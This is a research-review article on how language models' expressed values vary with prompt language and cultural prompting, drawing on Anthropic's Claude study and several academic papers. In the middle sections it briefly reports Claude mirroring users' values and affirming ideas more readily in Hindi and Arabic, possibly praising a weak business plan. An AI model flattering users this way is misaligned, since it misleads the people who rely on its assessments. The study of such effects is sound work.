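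The most common values were those of a competent assistant: helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Three quarters of all the values each appeared in less than 0.04% of conversations, and this long tail included values that feature in cross-cultural surveys, such as filial piety. A survey about divorce and obedience therefore covers only a small part of the values a model expresses in ordinary use.

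The values Claude expressed also depended on the user. When people mentioned authenticity, Claude often expressed that value too. It strongly resisted the user's values in only 3% of conversations.

Such mirroring could be mistaken for an effect of language, so Anthropic's 2026 study adjusted for the user's values. Its roughly 310,000 conversations came from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. The sample included roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. For every conversation, Sonnet 4.6 marked each of the 339 values as present or absent, first on Claude's side and then on the user's, and recorded the task and topic.

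The researchers reduced the 339 labels to four axes by finding values that tend to appear together. Replies that express warmth, for example, often express encouragement as well and are less likely to express rigor. Each value receives a weight on each axis, and the weights determine where a conversation falls. In simplified form,

position = Σ *w*<sub>j</sub>(*x*<sub>j</sub> − *e*<sub>j</sub>),

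where *w*<sub>j</sub> is the weight of value *j*, *x*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the reply expresses it and 0 if not, and *e*<sub>j</sub> is how often replies express it when the task, topic and user's values are similar. An invented example with four values shows how this works for someone who wants feedback on a business plan.

| Value | Weight | Expected | In this reply | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
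| Warmth | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Encouragement | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy | −0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | −0.12 |
| Rigor | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 |
| **Position** | | | | **0.73** |

The reply falls on the warm side, partly because it expresses warmth and partly because it is less rigorous than usual replies to such requests. To compare languages, the researchers averaged the positions of all conversations in each language.

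| Axis | Typical values at each end | Languages at each end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation and adaptability; responsible guidance and harm reduction | Arabic; English |
| Warmth or rigor | Positive framing and encouragement; accuracy and transparency | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance and critical thinking; brevity and compliance | English; Arabic |
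| Candor or execution | Intellectual honesty and humility; results and optimization | Dutch; Indonesian |

Claude's responses differed most between languages in warmth versus rigor and in candor versus execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more likely to use polite language and humour and to affirm the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic suggests that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could come away with different impressions of how good it is.

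### How much the language differences mean

Anthropic's post quantifies the differences between models but not between languages. On the warmth axis, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.17 standard deviations toward warmth and Opus 4.6 averaged 0.10 toward rigor. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen Sonnet conversation would be warmer than a randomly chosen Opus one about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Anthropic calls the differences between models small compared with the variation between conversations.

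The differences between languages may be large or small. With about 15,500 conversations per language, even a difference of 0.03 standard deviations would be statistically detectable, although no user could notice it. So although Claude is warmest in Hindi, a typical Hindi reply may not be noticeably warmer than a typical Russian one.

The four axes account for 15% of the variation that remains after the adjustments, compared with about 1% if the values were unrelated. They still don't capture most of what distinguishes one conversation from another. For instance, how often Claude appeals to family duty could differ greatly with little effect on any of the axes. The Decoder also notes that only the first two axes describe real trade-offs. Depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution.

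The axes mostly describe Claude's manner, and none measures whether it considers divorce acceptable or thinks a daughter should obey her parents. Claude might reply more gently to a father who asks about his gay son in Hindi than to one who asks in Russian, yet recommend acceptance to both. Anthropic's results are therefore compatible with the largely uniform advice that Piper found. But manner can affect the substance of advice. If Claude affirms a weak business plan in one language and criticises it in another, the two users may make different decisions.

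The adjustments for differences between users are also incomplete. The 2025 study recorded only the values that users stated explicitly, and 55% of conversations contained none. Someone who wants reassurance may show it only through their tone. Anthropic acknowledges that tone and style could influence the values Claude expresses. Some of the warmth in Hindi might therefore be a response to how Hindi speakers write to Claude. If so, the same model would be just as warm to an English speaker who wrote that way.

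Anthropic translated 800 conversations into eight languages to test whether Sonnet 4.6 labelled values differently depending on the language. This test does not rule out a remaining bias. Translated text may also lack the idioms and forms of address that are most likely to cause labelling errors.

A more direct test would be to translate users' opening messages, so that the requests are identical, and have each model write new replies in every language. Speakers of each language, instead of another Claude model, could judge whether the replies differed in warmth. Anthropic does not yet know which features of its training data cause the differences, and it leaves open how much of the variation is desirable.

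Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and other researchers can't rerun the analysis without access to the conversations. The company says the models' profiles match what users and its own staff had noticed, but staff impressions and a launch announcement are not independent evidence, and they concern differences between models rather than between languages. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a small pilot of outside access with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

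## Why the language of a prompt changes the answer

Differences like the one between Claude's replies in Hindi and in Russian have four main candidate causes, and each predicts something different.

| Possible cause | What should happen if it matters |
|---|---|
| The text available in each language | Changing the training text in a language changes the answers |
| Internal processing close to English | Different languages share internal representations, and altering these alters the answers |
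| Preference tuning, mostly in English | A tuned model answers differently from its untuned version |
| The developer's own choices | Models from different developers differ even when the prompt's language is the same |

These causes can work in opposite directions. Different text in each language should make a model's answers diverge, while shared processing and English-language tuning should make them more alike. Both could happen in one model, which might explain why Labat and colleagues found uniform answers about gender equality but varied ones about work and family. Researchers have tested the first three causes by changing a model's training or internal states. Most of the evidence on developers' influence comes from comparing finished models, which differ in many ways at once.

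### The text in each language

In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) tested whether fine-tuning a model on extra text changes the values it expresses. They used mT5, a small, older model that fills gaps in sentences. They had it complete 237 statements, which Arora and colleagues had made from World Values Survey questions, in 13 languages. They then fine-tuned it on text in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian and repeated the test. The text came from parallel translations of the Bible, the Quran and Wikipedia articles, so the researchers could change the language and keep the content the same. They also fine-tuned it on English news articles from the left-wing, centrist and right-wing press.

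Just 2,000 sentences changed many answers. Wikipedia and news text changed 7% to 35% of them, depending on the languages, and the religious texts changed 9% to 43%. Among the news sources, the most changes tended to come from Reuters, which the researchers had chosen as politically neutral.

The language of the new text made less difference. For each test language, the answers to mostly the same questions changed whichever language the model had trained on, and only 14% of the changes were unique to one training language. One possible reason is that the researchers recorded only which of two options the model rated more probable. If "important" has a probability of 51%, almost any further training can reverse the answer, while an answer at 95% will probably stay the same. Choenni and colleagues suspect that the model is more confident in its answers in some languages than in others. In Urdu,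 fewer than half of the answers stayed the same after the model trained on 10,000 sentences.

They also estimated which training sentences contributed most to each change. If a Bible verse's meaning had changed an answer, its Korean and Russian translations should both be among the most influential sentences for that change. Fewer than 5% of the most influential sentences matched in this way, so the verses' content may not be the main reason for the changes.

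The extra training also did not reliably bring the model's answers closer to those of the people who speak each language. After the model was trained on the Bible, its German answers correlated better with survey data from Germany (by 0.11), but its Urdu, Serbian and Vietnamese answers correlated worse with data from Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam (by 0.11, 0.08 and 0.14). The experiment therefore shows that training on more text changes a model's answers, but gives little evidence that the model learns a culture's values from the content of that text. A few thousand sentences are also a poor substitute for pretraining, which uses billions of words.

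*Double Trouble* (2026) studied models pretrained on English and one of eight other languages. The second language changed how the models represented English text internally, and the change was larger than the average difference between English-only models that started from different random settings. It remained when the researchers gave the models the same amount of English and the same English documents. Languages thus affect one another during pretraining, but the experiment measured internal representations, not answers about values.

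There is weaker evidence that the amount or kind of training text explains particular cultural differences. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that a model's accuracy on questions about different countries depended on the language of the question, and that changing the language had a larger effect than adding random characters to the prompt. The paper attributes this to models having read different amounts about each culture in each language, but this is still a hypothesis because the researchers did not vary the training data. The same is true of Anthropic's suggestion that professional writing makes up too much of the text in some languages.

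### Reading a model's intermediate layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers. If it converted every question into something like English along the way, that could explain why its answers lean Western in so many languages. Researchers test this with a technique called the logit lens:

1. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer updates that vector.
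2. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector *h* by a matrix *W*, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: *P* = softmax(*Wh*).
3. The researchers apply this last step early, to the vector from an intermediate layer, as if the model had to answer at that point.
4. They note the most probable word at each layer and see which language it belongs to.

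*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) used the technique on Llama 2 as it translated the French word "fleur" into Chinese. The last layer gave the correct Chinese character, but intermediate layers gave "flower", although the task involved no English. A single word could be a coincidence, so *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) added up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages at every layer.

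*Do Llamas Work in English?* argues that Llama 2's intermediate vectors represent concepts that happen to lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, so it would be too simple to conclude that the model translates the prompt into English and then starts thinking. The method is also less informative in the early layers, where, as *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) observes, the decoded words are harder to interpret. More importantly, finding the word "flower" in the middle of a model does not show that the model judges divorce or filial duty as an American would, because a flower is much the same thing in French and in Chinese.

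Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, studied moral concepts directly. They chose seven, including fairness, harmfulness and duty, and translated pairs of contrasting texts from English into 15 other languages. A pair for harmfulness, for example, consists of a harmless request and a harmful one. Write *r*<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> and *r*<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup> for the model's internal vectors at the end of the two texts in pair *i*. The concept's vector in that language is the average difference over *N* pairs:

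*v* = (1/*N*) Σ (*r*<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> − *r*<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup>).

To check that such a vector captures the concept, the researchers tested whether it could distinguish the two texts in new pairs. It did so at least 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, in every language known to be in a model's training data. Vectors for the same concept in different languages were most alike in the middle layers and less alike near the input and output.

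The outlier languages differed between models. In Llama 2, whose training text is about 90% English, the English vectors differed from the rest, and the other languages resembled one another. In BLOOMZ, whose text is about 30% English, the outliers were mainly the four rarest languages: Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa. This suggests that the mix of training text shapes how a model represents moral concepts, but the evidence is correlational because the model families differ in more than their training text.

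The Llama 2 result fits poorly with the idea that models process prompts in English. If the model converted every moral question into English, the English vectors should closely match those for other languages. Both findings are easier to explain if models' representations only lean toward English.

Xu and colleagues also added the English vector for harmfulness to Llama 2's internal states. This changed how the model responded to harmful requests in the other languages too, so the languages must share part of the mechanism behind refusals. But all the test material was machine-translated from English datasets, so the study can show whether a model separates the same texts in the same way in Swahili and English, but not whether it represents fairness as Swahili speakers understand it.

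### Knowing the local answer without giving it

A model may also know what is typical of a country but fail to use that knowledge when the language is the only cue. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange, as most English speakers would. When the question mentioned Japan, it answered green, the usual colour there.

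To measure the gap, they gave seven models questions with two options, one American and one from another country. A question might ask whether George or Sergey is the more likely name "here". One version of the prompt was in English and began with "I live in Russia", while the other was in Russian and named no country. The English prompt usually produced the local answer over 10 percentage points more often. The largest gap was 68 points, for Aya 8B in Bengali, although Aya's developers built it to be multilingual. Larger models had smaller gaps, with 22 points for Gemma 2 27B and 35 for Gemma 2 9B. Opening the prompt with a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, removed much of the gap.

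A default to American answers does not fully explain these results. Gemma 2 9B chose the American option about 60% of the time when English prompts named no country, and about 90% of the time when they said the user lived in the United States. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that English is too widely used to point to one country.

They then used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another, to find where in Gemma 2 9B the cultural cue takes effect. They ran the question in English with the options numbered 1 and 2, and in Russian with the options lettered A and B. They replaced the vector for the last token in the English run with the one from the Russian run, testing each layer separately.

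- **Early layers.** The replacement had little effect, because the model could still take in the rest of the English prompt.
- **Late layers.** The model answered with a letter, so the vector already contained the finished answer to the Russian prompt.
- **Layers 23 to 30, roughly.** The model answered with a number, as the English prompt required, but became more likely to choose the Russian name. The vector had carried over the cultural setting without the answer itself.

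A sentence naming the country took effect in the same layers, but more strongly. The evidence is experimental because the researchers changed only the internal state and the answer changed with it. The stronger effect of naming the country could explain why the Anthropic model that Durmus and colleagues tested moved toward Russian opinion when the prompt mentioned Russians but not when it was in Russian. However, the test questions concerned names, cities and cultural facts, and a model can know that Sergey is a common name in Russia but still give everyone the same advice about divorce.

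### Preference tuning in English

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared base models with the chat models made from them. The nine models, all now old, came from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. The study scored how similar each model's answers to 245 survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA were to those of people in seven countries.

Before tuning, Llama 2 was slightly closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, by 2.5 points out of 100. The chat version was closer to American opinion by 3.5 points. The American lead over Jordan grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points, and the lead over China from 1.4 to 3.1. The gaps with Germany and Australia did not change significantly. The other models showed similar trends.

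Three of the four chat models were tuned on GPT-4's preferences rather than people's, so American raters may not be to blame. The fine-tuning data used before this stage was also mostly in English, 99.9% in one case and 87% in another. Ryan and colleagues studied published models rather than tuning their own, so they could not tell which part of the training was responsible.

They also used the reward model behind Starling, one of the chat models, to rank countries. A reward model is a separate program that scores answers during preference tuning. Its ranking closely matched the views of Americans in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93), but Starling's own ranking stayed close to that of its base model. They conclude that preference tuning has little effect on topics missing from the tuning prompts, where the model's answers still depend on its pretraining. That would also fit the finding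 by Durmus and colleagues that more training on human feedback hardly changed whose opinions a model's answers resembled.

The opinion test did not vary the prompt's language, so this comparison is more about the Western default than about differences between languages. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) tuned two small models toward left-wing or right-wing views and then tested them in five Western languages. Opinions shifted in all five languages, and for most policy issues the size of the shift did not differ significantly between them.

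Tuning of this kind therefore seems to shift a model's answers in the same direction across languages, at least Western ones. It can help explain why models take similar positions on some subjects in every language, but it is a less likely source of the remaining differences. Labat and colleagues also found that models were more consistent after instruction training. It is unknown whether the effects of tuning in English would carry over equally well to Hindi or Swahili.

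### The developer and the prompt's language

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) separated the effects of the prompt's language and the model's country of origin. The researchers took 30 political issues concerning the United States and 30 concerning China from news coverage, and asked two American and two Chinese models to write letters, reports, stories and other texts about them. Each model received 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. The researchers checked labels from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, against human ones, then used it to label the position each text took.

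The table adds up the texts labelled "mostly" or "only" critical, as a percentage of each model's replies.

| Model | Critical on China issues, in English | Critical on China issues, in Chinese | Critical on US issues, in English | Critical on US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 33 | 18 | 11 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | 40 | 33 | 18 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 34 | 15 | 19 | 30 |
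| Qwen 3 (China) | 27 | 11 | 19 | 30 |

All four models criticised China less often in Chinese. In English, DeepSeek-V3 was about as critical of China as GPT-4o-mini was, so a model's origin alone does not determine its position.

The pattern is different for the US issues. Across all 30 issues, only the Chinese models became more critical of the United States in Chinese, although Lim and Röttger make this claim about models in general. The American models became slightly less critical. Both American models and both Chinese models also wrote more one-sidedly positive texts in Chinese about either country. Some of the language effect may therefore come from a more positive tone in Chinese writing of this kind rather than from a political position.

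On average, changing the prompt's language altered the distribution of positions slightly more than changing the model's origin did (0.066 against 0.056, where zero means no difference). Language mattered more for many China-related issues, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, while origin mattered more for most US-related issues.

The evidence that a prompt's language affects the answer is stronger than the evidence that the model's country of origin does. Lim and Röttger changed the language while keeping the model and the question the same, so they can say that the language caused the difference, although not how. They could not change a model's origin alone, because Chinese and American models also differ in their training text, tuning and legal environment. With only two models from each country, the quirks of one can also affect the result. Lim and Röttger therefore call their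 findings on origin descriptive.

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026) is a broader study, covering 19 models and the six official languages of the United Nations. The researchers asked each model to "tell me about" 3,991 political figures, without mentioning opinions. In a new conversation, they gave each description back to the same model and had it rate how favourably the writer seemed to view the person. They then compared the ratings for people associated with causes such as environmentalism or nationalisation.

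When prompted in English, French and Spanish, the models described people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups relatively favourably. They favoured pro-China figures when prompted in Chinese and critics of the West when prompted in Russian. Each model rated its own text, so part of this pattern could come from models choosing "positive" more readily for some kinds of people in one language than in another.

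The differences between models from different regions broadly resembled the differences between answers in those regions' languages. Buyl and colleagues conclude that a model appears to reflect its creators' worldview. But a Russian developer probably also trains on more Russian text, so the same pattern could arise without any deliberate choice. The study's most striking comparison changes both the model's region and the prompt's language. American models prompted in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models prompted in Chinese.

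Differences between developers in the same country are more informative, because their training text is probably mostly in the same language. Buyl and colleagues found significant differences on progressive values among the American models alone. These differences could still come from the training text, though developers choose that text.

Some models also refuse more often in one language than in another. In Lim and Röttger's data, DeepSeek-V3 refused 0.5% of the prompts about China in English and 3.7% in Chinese, while Qwen 3 refused 1.7% in English and 5.3% in Chinese. The American models' refusal rates hardly differed between the two languages. Lim and Röttger also report that DeepSeek at first answered questions about Tiananmen Square candidly and later began to refuse them. A developer can add such a restriction without changing the text a model learned from, but outsiders cannot see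 what DeepSeek changed.

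## Prompting in the local language or from a country's perspective

Veselovsky and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the usual Japanese answer about the colour of pumpkins when the question mentioned Japan, but not when it was in Japanese without mentioning the country. Naming the country might bring out local values in the same way. Cultural prompting is based on this idea, and researchers using it tell the model to answer as a person from a named country. In native-language prompting, they ask the question in the country's main language and give no other cue. Researchers can use either cue, both or neither, so each survey question has four possible forms.

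| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | How important is religion in your life? | Reply from the perspective of a German person. How important is religion in your life? |
| **German** | Wie wichtig ist Religion in Ihrem Leben? | Antworten Sie aus der Sicht einer deutschen Person. Wie wichtig ist Religion in Ihrem Leben? |

Both remedies are easy to apply because neither requires further training. A company can name the country once in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user writes anything. Researchers have to compare all four forms to find out what each cue contributes, but most studies use only two or three.

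### Distance on the cultural map

In the best-known test of cultural prompting, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Yan Tao and colleagues gave five GPT models the ten survey questions that determine a country's place on the Inglehart-Welzel map. The questions cover topics such as happiness, trust, national pride, homosexuality and abortion. All the prompts were in English. The plain version told the model that it was an average human being, and the cultural version told it that it was someone born and living in a particular country.

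Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure with other models. They turned ten answers into a point on the map as follows:

1. They subtracted the human average from each answer and divided the result by the human standard deviation, so that questions with different scales counted equally.
2. They multiplied the ten results by weights calculated from people's answers and added them up, once for each axis.
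3. They rescaled the two totals to match the published map. The survival versus self-expression score, for example, is 1.81 times the total plus 0.38.
4. They averaged the points from several wordings, such as "typical person" and "average individual".

If the model's point is (*x*<sub>m</sub>, *y*<sub>m</sub>) and the country's is (*x*<sub>c</sub>, *y*<sub>c</sub>), the distance between them is

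*d* = √( (*x*<sub>m</sub> − *x*<sub>c</sub>)² + (*y*<sub>m</sub> − *y*<sub>c</sub>)² ).

In an invented example, a country lies at (−1.0, −0.6), and a model with a plain prompt lies at (1.4, 1.2). The distance between them is √(2.4² + 1.8²) = 3.0. When the prompt names the country, the model moves to (0.2, −0.1), and the distance falls to √(1.2² + 0.5²) = 1.3.

With the plain prompt, all five models gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In the later GPT models, cultural prompting improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries and territories. For the rest, it did not help and sometimes made the match worse.

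The distance does not show whether a model has moved too little or too far. In the example, a model that moved to (−2.2, −1.1) would also be 1.3 from the country, but it would exaggerate the country's values instead of understating them. Errors can also cancel out, because the map reduces ten answers to two numbers. A model that overstates people's trust in strangers and understates their acceptance of homosexuality could still match the country's position exactly.

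Eren and colleagues found the same Western lean, and the same benefit from naming a country, in five models with publicly available parameters from Meta, Google and OpenAI. They then used a program called DSPy to search for better prompts than "You are a citizen of" followed by a country. The program uses a language model to generate instructions and keeps those that bring the answers closer to the target country on the map. The optimised prompts beat the handwritten one in most settings. Because they were selected only for reducing that distance, the result does not show that a model's advice or summaries would suit the country better. Eren and colleagues call for tests on practical tasks.

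### Language and country, separately and together

Because Tao and colleagues used only English, they could not compare the two cues. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared them in ten models from American, European and Chinese developers, all now old. They used 24 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and 39 from the World Values Survey, in the languages of 11 countries. Each question had four versions. Three were in the local language, with either no perspective, the perspective of "a human", or the perspective of a person from the country. The fourth was in English, from the perspective of a person from the country. They asked each model every version 12 times, which gave 332,640 responses in total, and left the version with no perspective out of the main analysis.

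Changing the language altered the answers about as much as naming a country did. On the World Values Survey questions, the standard deviation between countries averaged 16% of the mean answer when only the language changed and 18% when English prompts named the country. For people it was 21%. The models' answers varied almost as much as people's, but often in the wrong direction.

To check whether the models' scores differed between countries in the same direction as people's, the researchers correlated the two sets of scores across the 11 countries, separately for each question. A high correlation for the question about religion, for instance, means that the models tended to rate religion as more important in countries where people do. The researchers excluded World Values Survey questions on which answers hardly varied, leaving 23.

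| | Local language only | English, country named | Local language, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Hofstede dimensions | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 23 World Values Survey questions | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

All ten models reproduced differences between countries best when prompted in English with the country named, and worst when prompted in the local language alone, on both questionnaires. The gap was especially large for power distance, where the correlation rose from −0.04 with the local language alone to 0.62 with an English prompt naming the country. Even with these English prompts, the models reproduced some differences poorly, and the average correlation for motivation towards achievement was only 0.37.

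For each country, a second calculation compared the models' answers to all 23 questions with those of its people. The table gives the averages for the ten models. The first column is the baseline and shows results from the study's English prompts from a general human perspective.

| Country | English, no country | Local language only | English, country named | Local language, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
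| Egypt | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| India | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Turkey | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Iran | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| China | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Russia | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Brazil | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Japan | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Germany | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Netherlands | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| United States | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
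| **Average** | **0.39** | **0.47** | **0.55** | **0.57** |

By this measure, prompting in the local language helped somewhat, particularly for Egypt, India and Turkey. But for Brazil, China, Iran, Russia and Turkey, Hindi prompts brought the models' answers closer to people's than prompts in the country's own language did. The gap was largest for Russia, where Hindi prompts scored 0.41 and Russian ones 0.23. Switching from English to Hindi therefore seems to have moved the models generally away from their Western default rather than specifically toward Indian values.

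Naming the country helped more than changing the language, and doing both was hardly better on average than naming the country in English. But the combination worked best for India, Turkey and China, while English prompts were better for Egypt and Russia. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté suggest that models store and retrieve comparative knowledge about cultures better in English. Changing the language may also add variation unrelated to people's values, which would obscure the effect of naming the country.

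### The lean that remains

Neither prompting in the local language nor asking for a country's perspective removed the lean toward the answers of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. When English prompts asked for an Indian person's answers, the replies correlated at 0.72 with Americans' answers and only 0.20 with Indians'. Replies to prompts asking for an Arab person's answers matched Indians' answers better, with a correlation of 0.57. Japanese people's answers to these questions resemble those of Germans, Dutch people and Americans, which helps explain why Japan is among the four.

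A correlation can also improve while the models' answers remain far from people's. The next table shows average ratings of how justifiable homosexuality is, on the survey's ten-point scale. The models' figures combine all three kinds of prompt in the main analysis.

| Country | People | Models answering for that country |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1.60 | 7.75 |
| Turkey | 2.08 | 7.87 |
| China | 2.32 | 8.39 |
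| Russia | 2.60 | 8.21 |
| Japan | 6.71 | 9.30 |
| Netherlands | 9.03 | 9.98 |

The models gave lower ratings for Iran and Turkey than for the Netherlands, which is the right order, but the difference was about two points instead of seven. Some models never gave a rating below 5, whatever the prompt. In Egypt, the survey organisers did not ask this question or the ones about prostitution, casual sex and sex before marriage. Egypt's correlations therefore leave out several subjects on which models tend to be more permissive than people, so they may be too favourable to the models.

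The models' bias is only partly Western. They put protecting the environment ahead of economic growth in 98% of replies, whereas more than half of people surveyed in Egypt, Russia, Japan and the United States chose the economy.

### Tests on newer models

Cultural prompting does not work reliably in newer models either. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave Hofstede's questionnaire to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model answered 50 times with no country named and 50 times for each of six countries. Luther and Brown then added up the differences between a model's scores and a country's on the six dimensions. With no country named, five of the eight models were closest to the United States.

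Naming the country reduced the total distance by 22% for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States, but increased it by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. When told to answer as French people, all eight models gave answers closer to the United States than to France. GPT-5, for example, was 159 points from France and 75 from the United States.

Results also differed between models. Seven of the eight moved closer to the six countries overall, but Llama 3.1 moved 27% further away. The total for DeepSeek-V3.1 fell by 24%, from 1,037 to 792 points. (The paper puts this at 31%, apparently because it divides the reduction by the final total instead of the starting one.)

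These distances depend on constants in Hofstede's scoring formulas. The constants are unreported, and Luther and Brown chose values that put the middle of each scale at 50. Suppose a country scores 68 on a dimension, and cultural prompting raises a model's score from 50 to 60. The gap shrinks from 18 points to 8. If the constant were 25 points higher, the same answers would raise the model's score from 75 to 85, and the gap would grow from 7 points to 17. The poor results for France may therefore be partly due to the constants. The correlations that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté calculated across countries do not depend on them.

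*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the way a prompt mentions the country matters. The researchers put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models across 13 language-country combinations. One version of the prompt used the local language without mentioning a country. The others told the model that the user was from the country, asked it to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer.

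To score each version, they compared the model's reply with its answer to a plain English prompt. Write *B* for the plain English answer, *R* for the new reply and *H* for the distribution of people's answers. The improvement is

*d*(*B*, *H*) − *d*(*R*, *H*).

For questions with ordered options, *d* is the average number of steps between people's answers and the model's, as a share of the scale's length. The result is positive if the prompt brought the model's answers closer to the population's and negative if it moved them further away.

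| Model | Language only | User's country | Answer as a person | Predict a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prompting in the local language alone brought only Gemini closer to people's answers, and only slightly. Asking for a prediction of people's answers worked best for three of the four models. It beat asking for a person's own answer in all 13 language and country combinations for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but in only seven for Claude. Gemini's result is less impressive, though, because it gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction prompts, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

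Even the largest improvements left most of the gap. For GPT-5.4, asking for a prediction reduced the gap from 0.343 to 0.270. But a single answer cannot match a population that disagrees. If people's answers are spread evenly over a scale from 1 to 10, the best possible answer is 2.5 steps from theirs on average, a gap of 0.28. Much of the remaining gap may therefore reflect disagreement among people rather than the model's mistakes.

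A good prediction is also weak evidence about expressed values, because it may show only that the model knows something about the country. The version that only mentions where the user lives is closest to everyday use, and its effect was small in every model. Wedgwood and colleagues do not assume that a larger effect would be better, since a user who mentions their country has not necessarily asked for a different answer.

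The improvements were largest for questions about religion, gender roles and attitudes to work, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

### Why studies disagree about the local language

Durmus and colleagues found that prompts in Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not bring a model closer to speakers of those languages. *LLMs and Cultural Values* describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues (2023) in which an older version of ChatGPT generally matched people better in the local language than in English. The two results are compatible because Cao and colleagues also named the country in their prompts. They tested whether using the local language helps when the country is already named, while Durmus and colleagues tested the language alone.

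Rigouts Terryn and Bulté made the same comparison as Cao and colleagues and mostly got the opposite result about combining the two cues. Part of the disagreement may depend on how researchers score the match. On Hofstede's dimensions, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that English prompts naming the country did much better than prompts that named the country in the local language (0.53 against 0.28). When they compared each country's answers across all the questions, the combination was slightly ahead.

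Native-language prompting can appear to work well with one model and backfire with another. When only the prompt language changed, the correlation between the models' individualism scores and people's scores was 0.79 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but −0.31 for the Mistral model and −0.25 for Qwen. With 11 countries, a single correlation must reach about 0.6 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the negative results could be chance.

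Results also vary by subject. Averaged over the ten models, language alone gave a correlation of 0.62 for casual sex and 0.55 for the importance of religion, but −0.24 for whether science and technology have made the world better off. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that language had the expected effect on judgments about depression. Models judged it to be more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when given the same information in English instead of Chinese. An earlier study had found the same difference among people.

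Other findings concern consistency across languages rather than cultural alignment. For example, *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) found that models expressed fairly stable values within one language but different values in Chinese and English.

The evidence more consistently shows that changing the prompt's language alone sometimes helps, but less reliably than naming the country. Kwok and colleagues, whose work Eren and colleagues summarise, compared simulated people with real participants. They found that giving the simulated person a nationality improved the match, while changing only the language did not reliably do so.

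### Country prompts and stereotypes

The main objection to cultural prompting is that the model may reproduce a popular image of a country instead of its people's views. Some replies that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté collected are close to parody. When they asked Gemini to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, it described organising bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama began several replies with "Comrade" when answering as a Russian.

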